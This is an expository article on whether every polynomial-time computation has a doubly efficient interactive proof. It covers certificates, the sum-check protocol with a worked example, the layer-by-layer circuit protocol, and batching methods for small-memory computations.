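# Whether every polynomial-time computation has a doubly efficient interactive proof

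## What exactly is being asked?

In a doubly efficient interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted computer, called the prover, convinces a much weaker one, called the verifier, that the result of a long computation is correct. The two exchange messages, with the verifier using coin tosses to choose its questions, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the claimed result. If the result is correct, a prover can always get it accepted with a reasonable amount of work. The verifier almost certainly rejects an incorrect result, however much computing power the prover has.

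The obvious use is delegation. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives the example of SETI@home, which split radio-telescope recordings into chunks and sent them to volunteers' home computers to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A malicious volunteer could falsely report that a chunk held nothing. The suggested precaution was to send each chunk to several volunteers and assume that most of them answer correctly, which multiplies the work and fails if most of them lie. A proof of correctness would be better if checking it takes far less computation than repeating the search.

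Doubly efficient interactive proofs exist for computations that split well into parallel parts and for computations that need little memory. Nobody knows whether they exist for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which theorists usually treat as a feasible amount of time.

### Time, memory and depth

The time T of a computation is the number of elementary steps it takes. Its space S is the number of memory cells it uses, not counting the input, which the machine can read but not overwrite. Both grow with the length n of the input, and the theory is mostly about how fast they grow.

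A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine at one step: the contents of its working memory, its internal state and its position in the input. It is about S bits long, and together with the input it determines the next configuration. Any claim about a T-step computation is therefore a claim that the machine, started in one configuration, reaches another after T steps.

Depth is defined for circuits, a different model of computation. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two earlier values into a new one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth D is the length of the longest chain in which each gate depends on the one before. With enough processors, independent gates could all run at once, so depth measures how long the computation takes with unlimited parallel hardware.

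For example, suppose the input has length n = 10^6 and the computation takes T = n^3 = 10^18 steps. A laptop that performs a billion steps per second would need about 32 years, while a data centre that performs 10^15 steps per second would need about 17 minutes. The data centre is therefore the natural prover and the laptop is the natural verifier.

Computations with the same n and T can differ greatly in memory and depth. Suppose a program searches a list of a million numbers for three that add up to zero by trying all 10^18 triples. (Faster methods exist.) It needs only about 60 bits of memory to keep track of the current triple, plus some scratch space for the addition. The depth is also small, because a circuit can test all the triples at once and combine the answers in a tree of about 60 levels.

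Now suppose instead that the program simulates a row of a million cells, each on or off, and that in every round each cell updates based on its neighbours. After 10^12 rounds the program has also made 10^18 updates. But it has to store the whole row, a million bits, and the obvious circuit has a depth of at least 10^12, because each round depends on the one before. For some update rules, nobody knows how to compute a later round without simulating every round in between.

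Complexity theory sorts problems with a yes-or-no answer into classes according to these measures:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in about n^k steps for a fixed exponent k, which may be 1 or 3 or 100.
- L contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory proportional to log n. So small a memory has only polynomially many configurations, and a machine that returned to one of them would loop forever, so every problem in L is also in P.
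- NC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size solve with a depth of at most a fixed power of log n. These are the problems that parallel hardware speeds up dramatically.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, with no limit on time. It includes all of P, since a machine cannot fill more memory cells than it has steps.
- TISP(T, S) contains the problems that one algorithm solves within time T and space S at once. A problem with one fast algorithm and a different one that is sparing with memory need not belong to it.

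L is contained in NC, NC in P, and P in PSPACE. Most researchers believe all four differ, but nobody has proved that P differs from L or from PSPACE.

A verifier cannot read a circuit of 10^18 gates, so results about circuits usually concern uniform circuits, meaning that a short program using very little memory can compute any gate's type and which gates feed it. The definition of NC above assumes uniform circuits.

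### Proofs that use coins and questions

Goldreich (2018), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, defines an interactive proof for a set of true claims through two conditions:

- Completeness: for every true claim, the verifier always accepts after talking to the honest prover, that is, the prover that follows the protocol.
- Soundness: for every false claim and every strategy that a prover might adopt, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1/2.

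The parties can reduce the error of 1/2 by repeating the procedure. After 40 independent runs, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below one in a trillion and has done only 40 times the work. This probability is only over the verifier's coin tosses. The bound holds for each false claim separately, so a dishonest prover can't exceed it by choosing a particular input.

The honest prover appears only in the completeness condition, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including one with unlimited computing power. Limiting the honest prover's running time therefore makes the requirement harder to meet without weakening soundness.

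The older kind of proof is a certificate, a fixed text that the verifier checks without questioning the prover. For the claim that some three numbers in the list add up to zero, their positions are a short, easily checked certificate. The opposite claim, that no three do, has no obvious certificate of this kind. The prover could send a record of all 10^18 tests, but the verifier has no time to read it. Checking a random sample doesn't help either, because if exactly one test gives zero and a dishonest prover has falsified that entry, a sample of a million entries finds it with a probability of 10^-12.

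The verifier's random coins become useful once the prover must encode its results in a form that spreads errors out. The standard tool is a polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points. Suppose the prover must send a polynomial of degree at most 1,000 that summarises many intermediate results, over a field with about 10^18 elements. If it sends a wrong one, the wrong and right polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most about 10^-15. The verifier picks a random point and asks the prover to justify the polynomial's value there. This gives them a new, simpler claim, and they repeat the process until the remaining claim is small enough for the verifier to check directly.

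The prover must send its polynomial before it learns the random point, because a dishonest prover that knew the point could choose a wrong polynomial with the right value there. A proof written in advance cannot enforce this order. Interaction adds nothing if the verifier tosses no coins, because the prover can then predict every question and write down the whole exchange beforehand as a certificate.

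### The question with its quantifiers

Is it true that for every problem in P there are an honest prover, a verifier and two constants a and c such that, on inputs of length n,

- the honest prover takes at most about n^a steps,
- the verifier takes at most about n · (log n)^c steps, counting the time it spends reading messages,
- the verifier accepts every true claim when it talks to the honest prover, and
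- the verifier rejects every false claim with probability at least 1/2, whatever strategy the other side follows?

Most of the difficulty lies in the order of "for every" and "there are", which lets both constants depend on the problem. If a computation takes n^10 steps rather than n^3, the honest prover may take correspondingly longer, but the verifier's bound still contains n to the first power, and only its logarithmic factor can grow. For an input of a million symbols, the computation grows from 10^18 steps to 10^60, and the verifier must still finish in little more than the time it takes to read the input. The answer is yes only if every problem in P has such a protocol, whatever its exponent, so one problem without a protocol is enough for a no.

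The question is open only because the verifier's time is limited. A polynomial-time verifier could ignore the prover and compute the answer itself, a case that Goldwasser and colleagues conceded was not very interesting. Limiting only the verifier's memory would not make the question hard either. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) proved, in the full version of *Delegating Computation*, that every problem in P has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time honest prover and a verifier that uses logarithmic memory and polynomial time.

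Without the limit on the honest prover, a protocol could satisfy the definition even if no one could build a machine to run the prover, and a true claim would then go unproved in practice. The limit also explains why the question is about P and not some larger class. If both parties run in polynomial time, a single computer can simulate them and output the verifier's decision, so any problem with a doubly efficient proof already has an efficient randomised algorithm.

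A positive answer would not by itself produce a usable system, because the honest prover's running time only has to be polynomial. A prover that takes T^2 steps meets this requirement, but in the running example that is 10^36 steps, which would take the data centre about 30 trillion years.

The question requires statistical soundness, meaning that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability no matter how much computing power a cheating prover has. This guarantee must not depend on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. Protocols that are sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power are called arguments, and the question has a different answer for them.

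### Two senses of near-linear

No verifier can do much better than linear time in general, because it has to read its input. Researchers differ in how much more time they allow. Vasudevan's lecture notes, *Computational Efficiency and Delegation* (2021), use the strict sense, n times a power of log n, as does the statement above. Goldreich deliberately keeps the term vague but also spells out a more liberal sense, in which a problem qualifies if for every ε > 0 it has a protocol whose verifier takes at most about n^(1+ε) steps. The protocol may differ for each ε, and its other resource requirements may grow as ε shrinks.

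Every verifier that is near-linear in the strict sense is also near-linear in the liberal sense, since any power of log n eventually falls below n^ε. But at n = 10^6, the strict bound n · (log n)^2 is about 400 million steps, while the liberal bound with ε = 0.1 is only about 4 million. Ignoring constant factors, the strict bound becomes the smaller one only when n reaches about 10^43. The two senses describe growth and don't show which protocol runs faster on a real input. The difference matters for comparing theorems, because the known protocols for computations of small depth meet the strict standard and those for computations with little memory meet the liberal one.

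Some recent work uses "doubly efficient" even more loosely. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) allows the prover time polynomial in T and the verifier any time polynomial in n. That definition makes sense for the computations studied there, whose running time can exceed every polynomial. But every computation in P would meet it trivially, because the verifier could do the whole computation alone.

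### Where the question came from

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the mid-1980s, as did Babai in a closely related form, about two decades before researchers began requiring the honest prover to be efficient. At first, researchers wanted to know how much a polynomial-time verifier could learn from a prover with unlimited computing power. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, found that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those that a computer can solve with polynomial memory (IP = PSPACE).

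This lets the verifier check a computation in time polynomial in n and S, even if T is extremely large. But the honest prover needs 2^O(S log S) steps, according to *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), and that number depends on the computation's memory, not on its running time. Roughly speaking, the prover has to add up values over all the configurations the memory could hold, while the machine itself passes through only T of them.

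In the running example, this bound is far too large. The search through all triples takes 10^18 steps and needs only about 60 bits of memory, but 2^(S log S) is more than 10^100, ignoring the constant hidden by the O in the exponent. For the row of a million cells, it has six million digits. Restricting the old protocols to easy problems did not help either, because, as Goldwasser and colleagues pointed out, the honest prover took more than polynomial time even for problems in L.

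Their 2008 paper replaced Merlin with a prover limited to polynomial time, which they called a "muggle", J. K. Rowling's word for a person without magical powers. They asked which problems in P have interactive proofs with such a prover and a verifier that runs far faster than the computation. They also wanted the length of the messages to be at most a power of the logarithm of the computation's size, which the present definition does not require. They gave a first answer for circuits of small depth. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2020), in *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation*, answered the same question for computations that use little memory.

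The question in both papers is which problems have such proofs. Vasudevan's notes address whether every problem in P has one, and describe this as unlikely because it would mean that every problem in P can be solved with near-linear memory.

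## Which computations can already be checked through certificates or small depth?

For some problems in P, the prover only has to send the solution. One example is deciding whether a graph has a perfect matching, which is a way to pair up all its vertices (points) so that an edge joins each pair. The prover finds a perfect matching with a standard polynomial-time algorithm and sends the list of pairs. The verifier then checks in linear time that every vertex appears exactly once and that every pair is an edge. If the graph has no perfect matching, no list can pass this check, so the verifier doesn't need to use randomness or ask the prover questions.

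Goldreich gives several more examples of this kind. In the maximum flow problem, the input is a network of pipes with limited capacities, and the task is to find how much can flow from a source to a sink. The prover shows that an amount is possible by listing the flow through each pipe. To show that no larger amount is possible, the prover also sends a cut, a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the sink. All flow must cross the cut, so the cut's total capacity is an upper limit. By a classical theorem, the largest flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut, so the prover can always find a flow and a cut that match.

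Linear programming generalises this. A linear program asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, such as the largest value of 3x + 2y when x and y are at least zero and

- x + y ≤ 4,
- x + 3y ≤ 6,
- x ≤ 3.

The point x = 3, y = 1 satisfies all the constraints and gives 3x + 2y = 11. To prove that no other solution does better, the prover sends a multiplier for each constraint, here 2, 0 and 1. Adding twice x + y ≤ 4 to x ≤ 3 gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, so 11 is the maximum. By duality, such multipliers exist for every linear program that has an optimal solution, and the verifier only needs to multiply and add. The numbers in an optimal solution can have many more digits than those in the input, so Goldreich pads the input to the length of the solution.

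A last example is finding a t-clique, a set of t vertices in which every two share an edge. The prover sends the names of the t vertices. In a graph with 1,000 vertices, six names take about 60 bits, and the verifier checks that all 15 edges between them are present. Trying every ordered list of six vertices takes about 10^18 steps.

For each of these problems, a polynomial-time prover can find the certificate. A solution to a large scheduling problem may be just as easy to check, but it doesn't give a doubly efficient proof if no one knows how to find it in polynomial time.

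### Why linear programming does not settle the question

Linear programming is P-complete, which means that a translation using very little memory turns any problem in P into a linear program. This suggests a simple doubly efficient interactive proof for every polynomial-time computation. The parties would translate the computation into a linear program, the prover would solve it, and the verifier would check the solution and its multipliers in near-linear time.

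The trouble is that the usual translation turns a circuit for the computation into a linear program at least as large as the circuit. We can assume that every gate is a NAND gate, since these gates suffice to build any circuit. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. For a gate with inputs a and b and output g, the translation writes the constraints g ≥ 1 − a, g ≥ 1 − b, g ≤ 2 − a − b and g ≤ 1. When a and b are each 0 or 1, these constraints force g to take the correct value. The linear program therefore has a variable for every gate, and its only solution is the list of all gate values.

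If the computation takes n^k steps, the program has size about n^k, so a verifier that runs in time near-linear in the program's size also takes about n^k steps. In the example with n = 10^6 and T = 10^18, the certificate would contain at least 10^18 numbers, and checking it would take as much work as running the computation. The certificate would amount to a full record of the computation, which is too long for the verifier to read.

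The verifier can't translate every problem in P into a linear program in near-linear time. Linear programs of size N can be solved in about N^c steps for some fixed exponent c. If such a translation existed, the resulting program would have near-linear size, so every problem in P could be solved in little more than n^c steps. But by the time hierarchy theorem, P contains problems that need a larger exponent than c.

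Completeness is more useful for NP, the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time verifier can check. If a translation raises the input length to the tenth power, the verifier's running time is still polynomial in the original length. A near-linear verifier's running time would no longer be near-linear in the original length. A protocol for one P-complete problem therefore covers only that problem and any others that translate into it with almost no increase in length.

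### Counting cliques with a polynomial

When the prover instead claims that a graph contains no t-clique, it has no set of vertices to show. If the graph has N vertices, the input is a table of N^2 entries that records which pairs of vertices share an edge, so the input length n is N^2.

The t-clique problems are a good test because their running time seems to grow without limit as t grows. Goldreich cites the conjecture that finding a t-clique takes time N^(ct) for any constant c below a third of the exponent of matrix multiplication. If so, no single exponent bounds the running time for every t, yet the verifier must still run in near-linear time for each t.

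The proof starts by turning the claim into a sum. Let e(u, v) be 1 if an edge joins u and v, and 0 otherwise, including when u = v. For t = 3, consider the product

e(u, v) · e(v, w) · e(u, w).

The product is 1 if u, v and w form a triangle and 0 otherwise. Summing it over all N^3 choices of u, v and w counts every triangle six times, once for each order of its vertices, so the graph has no triangle exactly when the sum is zero. For general t, the product has a factor for every pair among t vertices, and the sum has N^t terms.

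The random-point method from the previous section works on polynomials, but e is a table. To convert it, the parties first number the vertices in binary, so that each vertex has a name of log N bits. For each ordered pair of vertices that share an edge, they write a product with one factor for each bit of the two names. The factor is x if the bit is 1 and 1 − x if it is 0, where x is the variable for that bit. The product equals 1 when the variables are set to the names of that pair and 0 when they are set to the names of any other pair. The sum of these products is a polynomial that agrees with e on every pair of names and is also defined when the variables take values other than 0 and 1. This polynomial is called a low-degree extension of the table.

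Replacing each e in the product by its extension gives a polynomial P in m = t · log N variables. Each vertex occurs in t − 1 factors, so P has degree at most d = t − 1 in each variable. The parties calculate in a finite field whose size is a prime above N^t, so a positive count cannot wrap around to zero.

### The sum-check protocol

The prover must now show that the sum of P, over all 2^m ways of setting its variables to 0 or 1, equals a stated value v. The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan designed for the early results on interactive proofs, removes one variable from the sum in each round. Round i goes as follows:

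1. The prover sends a polynomial g in one variable z, of degree at most d. To compute it, the honest prover puts the random numbers from earlier rounds in place of the first i − 1 variables, puts z in place of variable i, and adds up P over all 0-1 settings of the remaining variables.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the current claimed value, and rejects if it doesn't.
3. The verifier picks a random element r of the field and sends it to the prover. The number r takes the place of variable i, and g(r) becomes the new claimed value.

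After m rounds, only a claim about the value of P at one random point remains. The verifier computes this value itself and accepts if it matches the claim.

A small case shows how this works. Take a graph with two vertices, 0 and 1, and an edge between them. It can't contain a triangle, so for t = 3 the sum is zero. Each vertex name is a single bit, and the extension of e is x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, or x + y − 2xy. The polynomial P(x, y, w) is the product of this expression for the pairs (x, y), (y, w) and (x, w). It has m = 3 variables and degree d = 2 in each. Let the field be the numbers 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo 101, and suppose that the verifier's random numbers are 5, 3 and 2. The honest exchange is then:

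| Round | Claimed value | Prover's polynomial g(z) | g(0) + g(1) | Random r | New claim g(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99z² + 2z | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 | 61 |
| 2 | 61 | 20z² + 81z + 81 | 81 + 81 = 61 | 3 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 20z² + 33z + 74 | 74 + 26 = 100 | 2 | 18 |

Finally, the verifier computes P(5, 3, 2). The three factors are −22, −7 and −13, and their product is −2002, which is 18 modulo 101. This matches the last claim, so the verifier accepts.

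Suppose that a dishonest prover claims the sum is 6, as it would be if there were one triangle. The true polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 0, so in round 1 the prover has to send a wrong polynomial whose values there add up to 6. A good choice is 100z² + 96z + 6, which agrees with the true polynomial at z = 1 and z = 6. If the verifier picks either of those numbers, the new claim is true and the prover can answer honestly from then on. For every other choice, the new claim is false. For example, if the verifier picks r = 5, the prover has to defend the value 57, while the true value is 61.

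Any wrong polynomial agrees with the true one on at most d points, so in each round a false claim becomes true with probability at most d/|F|, where |F| is the size of the field. Over m rounds, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most m·d/|F|. In the small case, this bound is 6/101, or about 6%. For six-cliques in a graph with 1,024 vertices, there are 60 variables of degree at most 5, and the field has more than 10^18 elements, so the bound is about 3 · 10^-16.

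The verifier picks r from the whole field because picking only 0 or 1 would mean examining just one half of the sum. A dishonest prover could then put the whole error into one half and escape with probability 1/2 in each round. The verifier would catch it only by choosing the half containing the error in every round, which has a probability of about 10^-18 over 60 rounds.

### What the proof costs

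The verifier's main work is the final evaluation of P, which takes one pass over the edges for each pair among the t vertices, with about 2 log N multiplications per edge. For six-cliques and 1,024 vertices, that is 15 passes and at most a few hundred million multiplications. The prover sends 60 polynomials, each with six coefficients of about 60 bits, so the whole proof is less than three kilobytes.

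In *Simple Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems for Locally-Characterizable Sets*, Goldreich and Rothblum (2018) reduce the prover's work to about N^t steps, up to logarithmic factors. Evaluating P directly at about N^t points would require a pass over the edges for each point. Their prover instead skips the products in the extension of e that are zero. In an early round, most variables are still 0 or 1, so most of these products are zero. In a later round, fewer products are zero, but the sum also has fewer points, which offsets the extra work per point. Goldreich's survey gives the same running time for the prover and a verifier that runs in time near-linear in the size of the graph, for every constant t.

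The same problem also has written proofs, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier tosses coins to check it. Goldreich and Rothblum report that the best of these, by Björklund and Kaski, is about N^(ωt/6) long, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Since ω is at least 2, the length is at least N^(t/3), which exceeds the size of the graph once t is greater than 6. With interaction, the verifier's work no longer depends on t in this way.

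The protocol also works when the claimed number of cliques, v, is not zero. Goldreich and Rothblum extend it to a large class of problems they call locally characterisable. For these problems, the claim is that none of n^c conditions holds, where each condition is a small formula about a few input positions. The verifier runs in near-linear time for every c, and the prover takes about n^(c+1) steps.

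This class includes the running example of a list in which no three numbers add up to zero. Carmosino and colleagues also found a written certificate for this example, which takes about n^1.5 steps to check, or 10^9 for a list of a million numbers. The interactive verifier runs in near-linear time, but its prover, although polynomial-time, needs about n^4 = 10^24 steps. That would keep the data centre from the running example busy for about 32 years, compared with 17 minutes for the search itself.

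A large exponent in the running time is therefore no obstacle in itself. Searches through n^100 combinations have doubly efficient proofs as long as each combination is easy to test. These searches run many independent tests and add up the results at the end. Many other computations in P lack this structure because each step uses the results of earlier steps.

### Checking a circuit layer by layer

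Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum applied sum-check repeatedly to follow a computation through its stages. Their protocol works on a circuit arranged in D layers, with the output at the top, the input at the bottom, and every gate taking its two inputs from the layer just below. A circuit for a T-step computation has about T gates.

MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a set of lecture notes, begins with a simpler protocol that fails. The prover claims that the circuit outputs 1. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they are consistent with 1. If the claim is false, at least one of these values must be false. The verifier picks one at random, asks for the two values that feed it, and continues down to the input, which it knows. But the prover may lie about only one of the two values at each gate. The verifier then has to pick the false value in every layer,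 so in a circuit of depth D it catches the lie with a probability of only 2^-D. It could follow both values instead, but the number of values to check would double with each layer.

In the actual protocol, the prover makes claims about whole layers. It treats the gate values in layer i as a table, with a binary label for each gate. The low-degree extension of this table, V_i, is used as the extension of e was for graphs. A single wrong gate value changes most values of V_i over the field, so the verifier no longer has to guess where the error is. At each stage, the current claim is that V_i has a certain value at a point p.

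To connect this claim with the layer below, let W_i(g, a, b) be 1 if gate g in layer i takes its inputs from gates a and b in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. Since a NAND gate computes 1 − ab, the value of gate g is the sum, over all pairs of gates a and b, of

W_i(g, a, b) · (1 − V_{i+1}(a) · V_{i+1}(b)).

Only the pair that feeds g contributes to the sum. If W_i is the low-degree extension of the wiring table, the same formula gives the value of V_i at the point p. (The published versions differ in the details of this extension.) The claim about layer i then becomes a claim about a sum of values of a low-degree polynomial, which the sum-check protocol can handle.

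When sum-check ends, the verifier has to evaluate this polynomial at a random point. That requires the value of W_i at one point and the values of V_{i+1} at two points, q and q′. The verifier can't compute the values of V_{i+1} itself, because it would need every gate value in the layer. It could accept two claims from the prover and check both, but the number of claims would then double in every layer, as before.

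Instead, the prover sends a polynomial in one variable that describes V_{i+1} along the line through q and q′. The verifier reads off the two values it needs for the final check of sum-check. It then picks a random point on the line, and the polynomial's value there becomes the only claim about layer i + 1. If either of the two values was false, the prover's polynomial is wrong, so it gives a false value at almost every point of the line.

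The parties repeat this for every layer until they reach the input. The final claim is about the extension of the input, which the verifier evaluates in near-linear time.

The chance of undetected cheating doesn't accumulate enough across layers to matter. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, bounds the chance that the prover cheats successfully in each layer and adds up these bounds, which gives a total proportional to the number of layers, D, divided by the size of the field. A larger field can offset a larger D, and making the field a thousand times larger adds only about ten bits to each number.

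### Where depth enters the cost

The verifier evaluates the input's extension only once, at the end, but it runs sum-check and the step with the line again for every layer. Each run takes polylog(T) steps, meaning a fixed power of log T, so the total is near-linear in n plus D · polylog(T). The main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues has a looser bound, in which n is multiplied by a power of D. They note, however, that the verifier needs only poly(D, log T) steps if it is given the value of the input's extension, which confirms that the input adds to the running time only once.

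The protocol's verifier therefore runs in near-linear time as long as D is at most near-linear in n. This covers all of NC, where D is a power of log n. It also covers much deeper computations, such as one with a million layers on a million input bits.

The table below applies this to four computations on inputs of length n = 10^6. It assumes (log T)² steps per layer for illustration, since the real exponent and constants depend on the version of the protocol. The laptop again performs a billion steps per second.

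| Computation | T | D | Time to check the layers | Time to run it directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through all triples | 10^18 | about 100 | under a millisecond | 32 years |
| Row of a million cells, 10^6 rounds | 10^12 | 10^6 | about 2 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Row of a million cells, 10^12 rounds | 10^18 | 10^12 | about 41 days | 32 years |
| A 300-bit number updated 10^18 times | 10^18 | 10^18 | about 110,000 years | 32 years |

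In every case, the verifier also has to evaluate the extension of the input, which takes n · log n steps, or a fraction of a second. For the search through all triples, this takes longer than checking the layers. The row of cells still has a practical proof with a million rounds. With 10^12 rounds, checking is much faster than running the program, but its time is no longer near-linear in the input size. The fourth computation repeatedly updates one number, so almost every step depends on the one before. D is therefore close to T, and the verifier would finish sooner by running the computation itself than by checking a proof.

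This is also why the protocol doesn't settle the question for all of P, even though every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits. For a circuit of depth about T, the protocol gives only the small-memory, polynomial-time verifier from the previous section.

Skipping k layers at a time divides the number of stages by k but can multiply the verifier's work in each stage by about 2^k. Each gate depends on two gates in the layer below, and so on up to 2^k gates k layers down. Writing its value directly in terms of those gates can also double the degree of the polynomial with every layer. Skipping two or three layers may be worthwhile, but this simple approach can't reduce 10^12 layers to a million.

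Sometimes a shallower circuit exists for the same problem. A program with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so a circuit can write down a table of which configuration leads to which in one step, then combine the table with itself to cover two steps, then four, then eight. About log T rounds cover all T steps, and each round has small depth, so every problem in L has a shallow circuit of polynomial size. This method fails for the 300-bit number because the table would need 2^300 rows. But 300 bits of memory is still tiny compared with the input, and a different protocol for such computations uses their small memory directly.

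### Circuits too large to read

In every layer, the verifier must also know the value of the wiring polynomial W_i at a random point without reading the circuit, which is why the theorem assumes uniform circuits.

Even for these circuits, the verifier can't always evaluate the wiring polynomial quickly enough by itself. Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover supply the value and prove that it is correct. This proof is possible because generating the circuit takes little memory, and computations with so little memory have circuits with very regular wiring, whose wiring polynomials the verifier can evaluate alone. Goldreich instead replaces the original circuit with a larger one that first constructs the original and then simulates it on the input. The larger circuit's wiring is regular enough for the verifier to evaluate its polynomial directly, and the depth grows only by a logarithmic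 factor.

Neither method covers shallow circuits that can be generated in polynomial time but not with very little memory. Jin notes that nobody knows how to handle such circuits in general. Goldwasser and colleagues give a partial solution for a verifier that has time to prepare. It reads the circuit before it knows the input, stores the values of the wiring polynomial at a few random points, and later runs the fast protocol. The stored values work for only one proof, because a prover that had learned the points could tailor false answers to them.

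This restriction still allows the standard circuits that simulate a polynomial-time program, because they repeat the same small pattern at every step and a program with very little memory can easily generate them. The protocol fails to cover all of P because these circuits are too deep.

### Two methods that cover different problems

Certificates and small depth do not cover the same problems. A shallow circuit can check that a graph has no t-clique by testing all the candidates at once, but no known certificate for this is near-linear for every t. For linear programming, the dual multipliers serve as a certificate, but no one knows a shallow circuit of polynomial size. Linear programming is P-complete, so a uniform circuit of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth for it would put every problem in P into NC, which most researchers consider unlikely.

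The parties can also combine the two methods. The prover sends a certificate that is near-linear in length but slow to check, then proves interactively that it passes the check. This works whenever the prover can find the certificate in polynomial time and a uniform circuit of at most near-linear depth can check it.

For some update rules, no one knows a short certificate for the row of cells' final state after 10^12 rounds, or a way to compute that state with a much shallower circuit than one that simulates every round. Protocols that depend on small memory are also a poor fit, because the computation uses a million bits of memory.

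## How are computations with little memory checked, and how far had this come by 2026?

The program that updates a 300-bit number 10^18 times is too deep for the layer-by-layer protocol, but each of its configurations is only about 40 bytes. The prover can therefore send the verifier the full configuration at any step, and the protocols for small-memory computations use this.

### Cut-and-choose

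Rothblum (2026), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Arguments for Bounded-Space from One-Way Functions*, starts from the simplest such protocol, which is called cut-and-choose. The prover claims that the machine gets from one configuration to another in T steps. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the configuration that the machine reaches halfway.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to pick the first or the second half.
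3. The claim about that half becomes the new claim.

After log T rounds, the claim covers a single step, and the verifier checks it directly. For T = 10^18 this takes 60 rounds, in which the prover sends about 60 configurations, or just over two kilobytes for the 300-bit number. The honest prover does little more than run the program, and the verifier needs about S · log T + n steps.

This protocol almost never catches a dishonest prover. Suppose the prover claims a false final configuration but always sends the true midpoint. Then only the second half of the claim is false. If the verifier picks the first half, the prover can answer honestly from then on. The verifier catches the lie only by picking the second half in all 60 rounds, which has a probability of 2^-60, or about 1/T. It would have to repeat the protocol about T times to have a reasonable chance of catching the lie, which is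 more work than running the program.

Sum-check avoids this problem because a false polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point in a large field. But a single false step in a computation affects only one of the two halves, so the protocols below need another way to spread the error.

### Checking many claims as a batch

In 2016, Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum found a doubly efficient interactive proof for polynomial-time computations that use little memory. The prover cuts a computation of T steps into λ pieces at once by sending a list of intermediate configurations. The original claim then becomes λ claims about T/λ steps each, all of which must be true. Proving each claim separately would save no work, so the parties use batch verification, which checks many claims together with much less work than checking them one by one.

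A verifier can easily check a batch of claims by sampling if many of them are false. Berger and colleagues explain that when at least d out of k claims are false, a random sample of slightly more than k/d claims almost certainly contains a false one. But a dishonest prover needs only one false claim to cheat, and a small sample will probably miss it. A batch protocol therefore has to turn one false claim into many errors before the verifier samples.

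The 2016 protocol relies on unambiguous interactive proofs, in which only one answer to each of the verifier's questions leaves the prover a realistic chance of success. The parties run the proofs of all k claims in parallel, and the verifier asks the same random questions in each. The prover sends only a checksum, a short summary computed from all k of its answers. If every set of answers that fits the checksum deviates from the correct answers in many of the proofs, checking a sample of the proofs finds a deviation. Otherwise, one set that fits deviates in only a few proofs, and the checksum commits the prover to that set.

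A batch proof for λ consecutive pieces is also a proof for a computation λ times as long, so the parties can start with very short computations and batch repeatedly until they reach T steps. But every level of batching makes the proof longer. According to Berger and colleagues, the 2016 method multiplies the communication by at least ℓ^(1/ε) at each level, where ℓ is the number of rounds in the proofs being batched and ε is a small constant. This growth limits the method to a constant number of levels, so each level has to cut the computation into T^σ pieces for some small constant σ, which adds a factor of T^σ to the verifier's running time.

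Berger and colleagues' own protocol, which they describe as the first improvement in nearly ten years, multiplies the communication only by about ℓ and the number of rounds by a power of log k, so many more levels can be used. Roughly, with r levels, each level has T^(1/r) pieces, while message length grows to about (log T)^(r²), ignoring constants in the exponent. The two are about equal when r is close to the cube root of log T, which gives a factor of about 2^((log T)^(2/3)).

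### Batching the configurations themselves

Chen and colleagues simplified this approach in June 2026. Their protocol directly batches claims about configurations instead of batching interactive proofs. Uniqueness is automatic for these claims, because a deterministic machine can take only one path from a given starting configuration.

The protocol, Batch(t, k), handles k claims, each saying that the machine gets from one configuration to another in exactly t steps. The verifier doesn't read these claims while the protocol runs. At the end, it obtains a condition that the claims satisfy if they are all true and almost certainly violate if any is false. Not having to read the claims matters because the protocol calls itself on claims that the verifier never sees.

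Suppose there are k = 65,536 claims and the prover cuts each into λ = 256 pieces. It arranges the configurations in a matrix with one row per claim. A row contains the starting configuration, 255 intermediate configurations and the final one. Every two neighbours in a row make a claim about t/256 steps, so the matrix contains about 17 million short claims. The prover can compute the whole matrix, but the verifier has no time to read it. The parties proceed in four steps, where d is the number of rows by which two matrices must differ to count as far apart:

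1. The prover sends checksums of the matrix's columns.
2. The parties call Batch(t/λ, kλ) on the short claims. This gives the verifier a condition that the matrix must satisfy.
3. The parties run an interactive proof of proximity to check that the matrix fits both the checksums and this condition. It leaves the verifier with about k/d rows and a new condition on them.
4. The parties call Batch(t, k/d) on the remaining rows and check the new condition along the way.

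With d = 256, step 4 has only 256 rows to deal with. (In the full protocol, d is larger than λ by logarithmic factors.)

The parties don't need all four steps when t or k is small. If t is small, a shallow circuit can check all k claims at once, so they use the layer-by-layer protocol. If k is small, the prover sends the whole matrix openly, and they continue with the shorter pieces. The proof starts with the second case, because at first there is only one claim, about T steps.

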